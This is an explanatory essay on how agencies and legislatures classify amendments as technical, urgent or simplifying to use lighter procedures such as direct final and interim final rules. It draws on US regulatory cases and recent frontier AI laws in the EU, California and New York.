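# How procedural classification can weaken AI safety rules

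## How AI safety rules are amended and what the label on a change decides

Governments can usually change a law or regulation in more than one way. The ordinary procedure gives outsiders notice of the change, a chance to object before it binds anyone and, if its effects would be large, a published study of the likely effects. A fast track is any procedure that drops or postpones one of those steps. Before either procedure can begin, someone has to decide whether the amendment is a correction, an emergency measure, a simplification or an ordinary policy change. How much scrutiny the amendment gets depends on this decision, which is called procedural classification.

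The issue now has practical effects on frontier AI obligations, the legal duties of developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They may have to assess risks, publish safety frameworks (documents that set out how a company manages those risks) and report incidents. These duties are all less than two years old, and officials have already moved to loosen some and tighten others.

### One change, two routes

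Moving a compliance date is among the smallest amendments an agency can make to a rule. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) moved the compliance date for a rule requiring certain restaurants and food shops to disclose nutrition information for their standard menu items. The example comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

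Agencies ordinarily make such a change through notice and comment. They publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer the significant ones and only then issue a binding rule. HHS used a faster route, an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. An agency can generally do this if it finds good cause, meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

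| Step | Notice and comment | Interim final rule with good cause |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposal, with its legal basis and its content | Yes | No |
| Take public comments | Before the rule binds | Afterwards, if the agency invites them |
| Answer significant comments | Yes | Agencies usually promise to, but need not |
| Explain why the public had no say beforehand | Does not arise | A brief statement in the published rule |
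| Wait before the rule takes effect | At least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | The agency can waive the wait |
| Analyse costs and benefits, for rules with large economic effects | Yes | In an emergency, as far as practicable |
| Send the rule to Congress, which can reject it | Yes | Yes |

HHS gave two grounds for issuing the extension without notice and comment. It classified the extension as a rule of "agency organization, procedure, or practice", which is exempt, and it claimed good cause because the compliance date was so near.

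The claim that this change was merely procedural is hard to defend, because the date on which a duty begins is part of the duty. Until the new date, businesses did not have to give the information and customers could not count on getting it. The effect was also not small, since GAO reviewed only major rules, the 4 percent or so of federal rules with the largest economic effects, and this change of date was among them. The claim of urgency is more convincing. Businesses needed to know at once whether to comply, and months of comment would have told them too late. But HHS had known in advance when the date would fall, so any urgency that came from starting late was its own doing. GAO did not judge whether HHS was right, and took the stated reasons for every rule in its review as given.

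In the European Union, changing a date written into a law ordinarily requires another law. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, can each amend it, and it becomes law when both approve the same text. For a proposal with significant effects, the Commission normally first publishes an impact assessment, which compares the options, including doing nothing, and estimates their likely effects. The amendment that postponed the main deadlines for "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act by 12 to 16 months took from November 2025 to June 2026 to pass, according to the law firm Cooley.

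The EU also has a shorter route, the delegated act. When Parliament and Council pass a law, they can authorise the Commission to change specified non-essential parts of it by itself. The Commission usually consults national experts and publishes a draft for feedback. It then adopts the new text, which takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects within a set period. If a law let the Commission move a compliance date this way, a postponement would need no legislative proposal and no vote in favour, and Parliament or Council could block it but not amend it.

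### Who chooses the label, and who can contest it

The body that wants a change usually also classifies it. A US agency makes its own finding of good cause and explains it in the published rule, so outsiders may learn of the change and its classification on the same day. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside, and Congress can reject it by joint resolution, but the rule may well be binding in the meantime. Outsiders can act earlier against a direct final rule, which agencies use for changes they expect nobody to oppose, because a timely adverse comment can stop it before it takes effect.

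The European Commission decides while drafting a proposal whether to present it as simplification and whether to prepare an impact assessment. Parliament and the Council have leverage over the proposal because it cannot pass without them. Companies and campaign groups have much less, and a challenge at the EU's Court of Justice comes only after adoption.

There is a decent case for letting officials label their own changes. Federal agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year, and the officials who wrote a rule are well placed to recognise a misprint in it. Having an outsider review every correction could easily take more time than the fast track saves. But the officials who decide whether the public gets to comment in time would also have to defend the change in public, which gives them an incentive to avoid comment.

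### Technical, urgent, simplifying

Three labels do most of the work in justifying a lighter procedure, and each is a claim of fact that can be false.

Calling an amendment technical means claiming that the same people will owe the same duties, from the same date, under the same penalties. This is often plainly true. In 2020, for example, the Drug Enforcement Administration copied into its regulations some changes that Congress had already made by statute, and argued that public comment was therefore unnecessary. The test is to compare the duties before and after the amendment, because its length doesn't show how much it changes. California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Changing the exponent from 26 to 27 would alter one character but raise the threshold tenfold. A developer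 whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered at all.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with a memorandum attached. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she had agreed with the legislature to make "certain clarifications". The bill that followed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the Act's whole article. Among other changes, it cut the maximum penalties for developers tenfold, so that a first violation can cost at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm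 Morrison Foerster.

Some of the new text did clarify the law, and some strengthened it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), for example, points to a new state office with power to write further rules. But a tenfold cut in a fine is not a clarification. Calling the changes clarifications did not shorten the process here, because the legislature passed the amendment as a bill, but it might have done so in a system that lets clarifications skip a step.

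Calling an amendment urgent means claiming that there is no time for scrutiny because waiting would do harm. A reviewer can check this claim by looking at how long the ordinary procedure would take and what would go wrong in the meantime. In July 2021, four federal bodies issued an interim final rule to protect patients from surprise medical bills, under a statute that applied to insurance plan years beginning in January 2022. According to GAO, they conceded that notice and comment might have finished before January, but argued that insurers and others would then have had too little time to prepare. That claim is narrower than "emergency" and better, because a sceptic can test it against the preparation actually needed. The rule also shows that fast tracks can protect people sooner.

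A simplifying amendment is supposed to reduce the burden on firms while keeping the same protection. The Commission, for example, described its proposal to amend the AI Act as "targeted simplification measures". The lower burden is usually easy to show, because firms can count forms and hours. It is harder to show that protection is unchanged. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Switching to once a year would remove three in four filings. Whether protection stayed the same would depend on how much can happen inside a company between filings, which counting forms doesn't measure.

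### The obligations as they stand in December 2026

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and mitigate the "systemic" risks it poses. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice for doing so, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request information and access to a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment did not change the duties on these models.

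SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which pass the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

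Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

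New York's RAISE Act has become law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the state code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Under the original text, it would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, but one line in the amending bill substituted the later date. The amended Act closely follows California's and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration of large developers has opened.

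Federal commitments are largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House pact on independent audits and internal controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that Washington would stay with self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Because these promises have no amendment procedure, companies can drop or soften them without changing any rule. Procedural classification therefore matters mainly for the binding laws.

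### Why these rules need frequent revision

The binding laws use numbers and definitions that go out of date quickly. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the frontier of AI is "rapidly evolving" and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The State of California's official entry for that duty, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no end date. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and making them takes another law. New York's new office must report each year from 2028 and include any updates to the Act that it recommends. It may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

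Lawmakers who revise AI safety rules face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma: acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, and acting late leaves people exposed to serious risks. The paper proposes starting with rules that generate evidence and planning to revise them as that evidence comes in. In November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendations, also says that the governor had ordered agencies to fast-track two new laws on independent auditing and verification.

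Fast amendment therefore has a legitimate use, and people who want stricter rules have as much reason to want it as anyone. But the wording of an amendment may not show whether it maintains the rules or weakens them. SB 53 aims to cover the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. As computing power grows, raising the law's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 could be exactly the kind of update the legislature intended. It could also exempt developers whose models are still dangerous. The wording would be the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires knowing which models exist at the time and which developers the law would no longer cover. Public comment and impact assessment are ways to collect those facts before the change takes effect.

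## Changes called technical or uncontroversial: direct final rules

A US agency that wants to skip public comment on a technical amendment usually relies on the word "unnecessary" in the good-cause exception. It argues that comments would be wasted because nobody outside the agency cares about the change. Agencies can be wrong about that, so many issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects in time. By calling the change technical, the agency is then predicting that nobody will object, and outsiders can prove it wrong. How much protection this gives depends on what the agency accepts as an objection and whether anyone outside it reads the rule.

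### What "unnecessary" means

When Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, its committee reports explained "unnecessary" with the example of "a minor or merely technical amendment" in which the public has no particular interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), courts have generally accepted the claim that comment is unnecessary when the agency has no choice about what to do, so comments could not change the outcome, or when the rule matters little to the people it regulates. A meaningful objection from the public defeats the second justification because it shows that the rule matters to someone.

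The usual test comes from *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered manufacturers to cut nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy diesel engines by 95 percent by 2010. Most invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a technology that met the standard. Navistar chose a different technology, missed the standard, and kept selling engines by using saved emission credits. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would run out in 2012. EPA responded in January 2012 with a rule, issued without notice and comment, that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to two and a half times the standard if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine.

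EPA argued that the rule was minor because it amended only a few provisions, would not last long, and merely put numbers into an existing formula. The court rejected these arguments and struck the rule down. It held that comment is unnecessary only for a routine decision that is "insignificant in nature and impact" and of no consequence to the industry or the public. This rule plainly mattered to the two competitors that had paid to comply and were now suing. The court also held that the rule's short duration did not excuse the missing comment period, since agencies could then do almost anything without comment as long as it was temporary.

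The court's answer on the formula is the most useful part of the decision for AI rules. The court reasoned that even if EPA had only done arithmetic to set the penalty, it had first decided that Navistar's situation called for a penalty scheme, and that decision was neither routine nor minor. An agency that raised a compute threshold by applying a published formula could make nearly the same argument as EPA, but it would still have to show that nobody could reasonably contest its decision to apply the formula at that time.

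### From publication to effect

EPA invented the direct final rule in the early 1980s. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended it to the rest of the government in 1995. The current advice is in ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), and a rule that follows it goes through these steps:

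1. The agency publishes the final text in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It identifies the text as a direct final rule and briefly explains why comment is unnecessary.
2. The public has at least 30 days to comment.
3. The agency decides whether any comment is a "significant adverse comment".
4. If it finds none, the rule takes effect, normally at least 30 days after the comment period closes. If it finds one, it withdraws the rule before that date and, if it still wants the change, uses ordinary notice and comment.

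An unopposed rule can therefore bind people about 60 days after they could first see it. The agency avoids a second round of publication and may avoid some analysis too. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to study how their rules affect small businesses and other small entities, but only for rules they first publish as proposals.

Agencies sometimes publish a matching proposed rule alongside the direct final rule (Squillace, 2024, *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking*). If someone objects, the agency can continue with the proposal instead of starting again.

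The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention direct final rulemaking. The legal theory behind it comes from Ronald Levin, a law professor who advised ACUS in 1995 and restated the theory after a court case went against it (Levin, in *The D.C. Circuit Undermines Direct Final Rulemaking*). On his account, the agency provisionally finds that comment is unnecessary and then uses the objection period as a "reality check". It treats silence as confirming the finding and a serious objection as showing that the finding was mistaken.

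If the finding is sound, though, the law does not require an objection period. Squillace points out that agencies offer one partly to respect the public's wish to comment and partly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Making direct final rules easier to stop could therefore lead an agency that finds the objection period too troublesome to publish a final rule with no comment period and accept that risk.

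### What counts as an objection

Agencies write their own definitions of an adverse comment, and the definitions vary widely. According to Levin, one person can stop a rule at EPA just by saying they intend to submit adverse comments. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Direct final rulemaking*, is nearly as broad. The Department of Energy used a far narrower definition in a May 2025 Federal Register notice repealing some old grant rules.

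| Body | What stops a direct final rule |
|---|---|
| EPA | A statement that someone intends to comment adversely |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Any comment that criticises a provision, opposes the rule or suggests a change to it |
| ACUS (advice to all agencies) | A comment explaining why the rule is inappropriate, or why it is ineffective or unacceptable without a change |
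| Department of Energy, May 2025 | Comments that oppose the rule and raise a serious enough issue about "each of the independent grounds for the rule" |

Suppose an agency applying the Energy Department's last condition repeals an incident-reporting duty on three grounds: the reports are useless, they cost too much, and the statute never authorised them. A safety researcher rebuts the first two by showing that investigators use the reports every month and that each takes only an hour to write. Unless somebody also contests the legal ground, the agency could treat the objection as insufficient and let the repeal take effect. The department did agree to consider comments in combination, so a lawyer could contest that ground in a separate comment, but would have to do so within the 30 days.

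The condition has some logic, since if one ground is enough to justify a repeal, refuting the other two may not change the result. But the "unnecessary" exception depends on whether the public is interested, and a researcher who refutes two of an agency's three reasons is obviously interested. The department also reserved the right to answer significant objections in a new final rule, without withdrawing the old one and proposing it again, so objectors would get a reply but no ordinary rulemaking.

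In its November 2024 draft of revised advice, ACUS told agencies to invite comments on the substance of a direct final rule "or the agency's finding that notice-and-comment rulemaking is unnecessary", which would have let the public contest the classification directly. Lubbers (2024) objected in *Comment from Special Counsel Jeffrey S. Lubbers on Public Engagement in Agency*. He doubted that a comment saying only that the agency should have used the ordinary procedure ought to derail a rule, and he warned that the wording would make direct final rulemaking harder to use and easier to disrupt. ACUS left the words out of the version it adopted six days later, but kept the equivalent words for interim final rules.

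Lubbers was right that a one-line procedural complaint is easy to write and gives the agency no information about the rule. But his change disadvantages people who suspect that an amendment matters and can't yet show how, for instance because they would need to know which AI models a new threshold would exclude. They could object that the amendment needs a proper comment period, but that probably doesn't count under the adopted text.

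Whatever the definition, the agency applies it to comments on its own rule. In the case that prompted Levin's article, the Consumer Product Safety Commission used a direct final rule in September 2019 to update its safety standard for baby bath seats. The new standard incorporated parts of an industry code that the public had to buy to read. A legal group, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, objected that this was bad policy and denied people due process. The commission disagreed and let the rule stand. Levin argues that the commission only had to decide whether the objection was serious enough to need an answer in an ordinary rulemaking, not whether it was correct.

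A consumer then sued, and in *Milice v. CPSC* (2021) the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as filed too late. The court held that the 60-day limit for suing ran from publication on 20 September 2019. It therefore expired on 19 November, a month before the rule took effect and 11 weeks before the commission told the group that its comment did not qualify. On this reasoning, a careful objector has to sue before learning whether the objection has worked. Levin raised both problems with ACUS in October 2024, but the advice it adopted that December does not address the deadline for suing.

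### How often the prediction fails

Agencies issued roughly 100 to 300 direct final rules a year between 1995 and 2016, and few met any opposition. *Contestation of direct final rules during the Trump administration*, a 2018 Brookings study, counted how many the agencies withdrew after adverse comments. Agencies usually withdrew 5 to 10 percent, and the highest share before 2017 was 16 percent. In 2017, they published 169 direct final rules and withdrew 63, or 37 percent.

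To find out what had changed, the researchers examined all 79 withdrawn EPA direct final rules from 2005 (12), 2009 (6) and 2017 (61). On these numbers, EPA accounts for nearly all of the 2017 withdrawals. It issues more direct final rules than any other agency, but its very low bar for objections must also have contributed. The researchers then graded the 215 comments on the withdrawn rules that EPA later finalised by the ordinary route.

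| Year of the rule | Spam or unrelated | Some familiarity with the rule | Knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2009 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017 | 96 | 58 | 35 |

Half of the 2017 comments had little to do with the rules themselves. One person rewrote a Cole Porter song to insult EPA's administrator, and another comment read, in full, "bad idea". Much of the jump in withdrawals therefore reflects hostility to the administration and is weak evidence that EPA had misjudged its rules. A rule on Rhode Island's vehicle inspections drew 21 comments, the most in the sample, and the researchers could not explain why.

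The informed comments did have an effect. EPA explicitly accepted 16 of the 35 knowledgeable comments from 2017, compared with 3 of the 58 from people with some familiarity and none of the 96 from the least informed. Most of the accepted comments came from industry groups, and some mainly expressed support, but in a few cases EPA changed a rule to meet environmentalists' concerns. Objections seldom stopped a rule altogether. EPA appears never to have finalised 11 of the 79 rules, and some of those may still have been in progress when the researchers checked in September 2018.

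The study's clearest example of misuse is EPA's extension of the deadline for composite wood products to meet its formaldehyde emission standards. EPA received nine comments, seven of them knowledgeable, and the researchers concluded that the extension had probably been too controversial for a direct final rule. EPA seems to have repeated the mistake in July 2025, when it called comment unnecessary for small changes to compliance deadlines for methane emissions from oil and gas sites (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*).

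The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted direct final rules in 1997. Noah's *Governance by the Backdoor* cites a survey from a little over a year later, when the FDA had issued 13 of these rules and had already withdrawn five in whole or in part. Thirteen is a small number, but according to Noah a second survey a decade later found a similar pattern. The FDA was thus wrong about what people would find uncontroversial about as often as agencies were in 2017. Politics was much quieter then, so it can't explain the FDA's record.

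These figures count only mistakes that somebody noticed. The Brookings researchers did not examine the 106 direct final rules from 2017 that went through. Most were probably uncontroversial, as the agencies expected, but if one weakened a protection without anyone noticing, it would appear in the data as a success. No one seems to have checked these rules, and until someone does, the withdrawal rate can't show how many harmful changes the public misses.

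### The Energy Department's repeals

In May 2025 the Energy Department issued a batch of direct final rules to repeal regulations. Some of the repeals suited the procedure. The grant rules mentioned above had been obsolete since December 2014, when newer ones replaced them, and their repeal drew one comment. Other repeals would have rescinded civil rights protections, including a requirement that anyone building with the department's money make new facilities accessible to disabled people.

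This time the rules drew many objections. The attorneys general of 21 states and the District of Columbia (State attorneys general, 2025) sent a letter about the accessibility repeal, which they called "a significant adverse comment", and asked for the repeal's immediate withdrawal. American Council of the Blind's *Status on the Department of Energy's Direct Final Rule* (2025) reports more than 20,000 comments against that repeal. In July the department postponed four of the rules, according to Northey and Marshall's *DOE punts civil rights rules after public outcry* (2025).

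The department did not dispute that the objections were significant. Its notice of postponement, *Rescinding New Construction Requirements Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs* (Department of Energy, 2025), gives "the receipt of significant adverse comments" as the reason. Yet the department postponed the accessibility repeal instead of withdrawing it or issuing a new final rule that answered the comments. It moved the effective date from 15 July to 12 September 2025, then to 10 December, and then, in another notice, to 9 March 2026. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records a fourth delay, to 6 July. A later notice, copied under the same title on the federal document tracking site Bureauify, lists 28 December 2026.

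The Department of Energy has also repeatedly delayed a companion repeal, of its general nondiscrimination rules. In *Rescinding Regulations Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs or Activities* (2025), the department restated its promise to withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments, then delayed the rule again. By June 2026 it was extending the delay of another of the repeals until the Justice Department acted on the subject.

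Because of the objections, the accessibility requirement was still in force about a year after the repeal was first due to take effect. But the objectors have not obtained the ordinary rulemaking that is supposed to follow a withdrawal, and the repeal could still take effect on the next date the department sets. The department has kept the requirement in force by classifying the postponements as procedural and so exempt from comment. HHS used the same argument in 2017 to suspend a protection when it delayed its menu-labelling deadline.

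The department followed the standard procedure in its next attempt. On 29 May 2026 it issued a direct final rule attaching expiry dates to 21 parts of its regulations, including those on research misconduct and on protecting contractors' employees. Each part would lapse after a year unless the department acted to keep it. The department said it considered the change non-controversial, but commenters disagreed. One argued that the regulations could expire automatically even if the department never held the promised comment periods. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*.

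The department had also published an identical proposed rule on the same day as the direct final rule, and that proposal is still pending. It can finalise the proposal after answering the comments it already has, though ACUS advises agencies in this position to consider giving the public more time to comment. The department lost almost nothing by trying the fast track first, and an agency that loses nothing by calling a change uncontroversial has little reason to use the label carefully.

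An objection can also remove only part of a rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a similar expiry rule in October 2025. Someone objected to one provision, which the commission later rescinded. The rest of the rule took effect in December.

### Repealing a rule by calling it unlawful

"Unnecessary" can also mean that the agency has no choice, and in 2025 the White House tried to stretch this meaning. On 9 April, President Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to use the good-cause exception when repealing regulations they consider unlawful. The reasoning is that an agency may not keep an unlawful rule, so comments could not affect the outcome. Related directives listed ten recent Supreme Court decisions against which agencies were to check their rules.

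The argument that comment is unnecessary works when someone other than the agency has settled the question, as when Congress has vetoed a rule or a court has struck it down entirely. The agency is then only carrying out that decision. In *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020), cited by the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit let the Interior Department withdraw rules without comment because the court had already found that the department had issued them improperly. The judges added that an agency would have to take comments if it wanted to abandon a whole rule because a court had found part of it illegal.

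The directives went further, since they let the agency itself decide that its rule is unlawful. In 1982 the same court had held that whether a regulation is defective is a question "worthy of notice and an opportunity to comment". Hart-Curran and Kranz add that comment is useful even when the agency's new reading of the law is correct, because the agency usually still has options, such as repealing only part of the rule or rewriting it to fit the new reading, and needs to know who has relied on the old version. They concede that the law may be shifting. In a 2026 case the D.C. Circuit did not fault an agency for poorly explaining its change of position, because the judges agreed that the new reading was right and left no discretion.

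So far, few agencies have used the theory. The Energy Department took a different shortcut in April 2025 when it repealed a definition that limited the flow of water from multi-nozzle shower heads. President Trump had ordered the repeal a week earlier and declared public comment unnecessary. The department published a final rule with no comment period before or after, explaining only that it was complying with the president's order. It claimed good cause but did not make the finding, with reasons, that the statute requires. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all shower heads on sale already met the old standard.

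The shower-head repeal is trivial, but the method behind it could do real damage. In February 2026 the National Marine Fisheries Service used similar reasoning to lift a ban on commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument, and opponents are challenging that rule in court. Courts have so far rejected the idea that a presidential order excuses an agency from the usual requirements. In December 2025, for example, a federal court in Massachusetts held that the president's direction did not sufficiently explain a pause on permits for wind energy. But a court case takes time, and a repeal issued this way is binding from the start, whereas an objector can stop a direct final rule by sending a letter.

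### When the objection trigger works

Noah and Levin interpret the withdrawals differently. Noah concludes from the FDA's record that direct final rules have not worked as well as the agency hoped, since an agency that has to withdraw so many of them doesn't save much time. He also sees them as part of a wider habit of procedural shortcuts that evade checks by Congress, the courts and the White House. For example, the FDA came to rely heavily on guidance documents, which are officially nonbinding and can be issued without full notice and comment. Levin thinks the procedure is working normally when an agency withdraws a rule after a serious objection. He worries about agencies that receive such an objection and go ahead anyway.

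Levin has the stronger argument for anyone worried about weakening safety rules. A needless withdrawal delays an agency by some months, while a harmful amendment that slips through may do considerably more harm. But his defence assumes that a lack of comments means nobody objects, when it can also mean that nobody read the notice.

Regulated companies are the most likely to read these notices. Of the few dozen EPA commenters in the Brookings sample who clearly revealed an affiliation, 24 represented regulated industries and 9 were environmentalists. Relying on companies to object works well enough when an amendment adds a burden. When an amendment removes one, the people paid to read the Federal Register mostly benefit from it, so someone else has to object. In *Mack Trucks*, the objection came from competitors who had already paid to comply. At the Energy Department, it came from disability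 organisations and state attorneys general, who had staff to write comments and could see from the text exactly what their side stood to lose.

An amendment to frontier AI obligations might have neither kind of opponent. If it excused one developer that had fallen behind on its safety testing, rivals that had done the testing might well object. If it excused all the large developers, outside researchers, campaign groups and state officials would have to object instead. They would have perhaps 30 days to do so. To explain why a higher compute threshold was inappropriate, they might need to know how much computing power went into each company's models, and the companies do not have to publish that information.

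## Changes called urgent: the good-cause exception and interim final rules

A direct final rule gives objectors a few weeks to stop it. An agency that calls a change urgent can skip that step, so the rule binds people on the day they first see it and any comments come later. Emergencies sometimes require this. But an agency can also call the postponement of a safety duty urgent, because the compliance deadline is always getting closer. The postponement then starts to weaken protection while comments are still coming in.

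### What counts as urgent

The good-cause exception offers two grounds for urgent rules. According to the congressional committee report on the Administrative Procedure Act, notice and comment is "impracticable" when it would unavoidably stop an agency from carrying out its functions on time. It is "contrary to the public interest" when it would unreasonably stop the agency from fulfilling its duty. The definitions overlap, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies often claim both grounds and judges rarely separate them.

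Hart-Curran and Kranz quote an example from the Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act. An accident investigation shows the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated air safety, that a safety rule needs changing. The board can change it at once because passengers would be flying under the old rule during any comment period. In a similar case in 1995, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld helicopter safety rules that the Federal Aviation Administration had issued in Hawaii without comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Six years earlier, the same court had rejected emergency rules that the agency had waited two years to issue.

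Judges generally want evidence that the ordinary procedure would cause a particular harm. They also ask whether the agency created the urgency by waiting. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for a COVID-19 rule, while other courts have rejected claims of urgency after delays of six to eight months.

Costs to companies seldom count as good cause, since nearly every rule costs somebody money. The D.C. Circuit made exceptions in the early 1980s for urgent rules meant to protect poultry producers and the finances of federal employees' health insurance. In both cases, an unexpected court ruling had forced the agency to act quickly.

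### Effect first, comment afterwards

Agencies usually issue important urgent rules as interim final rules and take comments afterwards. Seidenfeld (2023), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, points out that an interim rule is binding law and also replaces the proposal on which the public would normally comment.

If an agency issues an interim final rule and then does nothing more, the new rule stays in force, whereas in an ordinary rulemaking the old rule stays in force until the agency finishes. Many interim rules never get a final version. Companies plan around the interim rule, which gives the agency a reason to keep it. Some critics may also see no point in commenting on a rule that has already taken effect.

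### Three postponements by EPA

In July 2025 EPA used interim final rules to postpone three sets of air-pollution deadlines that it had adopted in 2024, under the previous administration.

| | Oil and gas methane | Iron and steel | Coke ovens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rule published | 31 July 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 |
| EPA's main reason | Small changes to dates that companies could not practicably meet | Dates were imminent and mills could not meet them | Meeting the dates was infeasible |
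| What replaced it | Final rule, 3 December 2025 | Final rule, 3 December 2025 | Presidential exemption, 21 November 2025 |
| Length of the delay | 18 months for most requirements | Until April 2027 | Two years |
| Court ruling on good cause | None | None | None |

The oil and gas rule limits emissions of methane and other pollutants from wells and equipment. EPA had called its changes too small to need public comment, but in November it estimated that the final version would affect hundreds of thousands of sources and save about $750 million in compliance costs over 11 years, S&P Global reports. A change of that size seems very likely to interest the public.

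Environmental groups sued on the day the interim rule appeared. On 18 August they asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down without a full hearing, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database. Inside EPA's *Court Defers Decision On Quickly Vacating EPA Methane Compliance Delay* (2025) reports that on 19 November the judges put off their decision and asked EPA how its final rule was progressing. A week later EPA announced the final rule, which it said left the 18-month extensions unchanged. The court then dismissed the case as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect, without deciding whether EPA had good cause.

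The groups had to start again. They challenged the final rule on 3 December and soon asked the court to strike it down or hear the case quickly, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*. When the judges heard the case, they seemed unsure that EPA had behaved properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*. But the 18 months end in late January 2027, so a win in December 2026 would bring the deadlines forward by two months at most. Scripps News' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) reported in October that the administration was also planning to loosen the methane rule itself. If it does so soon enough, some companies may never have to meet the original requirements.

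The iron and steel rule applies to only eight mills, owned by two companies. EPA argued that taking public comment was impracticable because several deadlines were imminent and the mills could not meet them. This argument confuses whether the mills had time to comply with whether the public had time to comment. EPA defended its finding in court by citing its "diligent evaluation" of complaints that several standards were unworkable, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Emission Rule Extension for Iron and Steel Sector* (2025). That evidence bears on whether the mills could comply. Steel companies had asked EPA to reconsider the rule in June 2024, so a court might well have asked why the agency could not have taken comments during the following year.

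No court got that far. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the interim rule or strike it down early, because the answer was not clear enough for a summary ruling, according to E&E News' *Court spurns enviro bid to toss steel industry break*. EPA issued its final rule after the challengers filed their opening brief. This time the court joined the challenges to the interim and final rules, so it could still rule on good cause. It heard argument in May 2026 and decided the case on 17 July.

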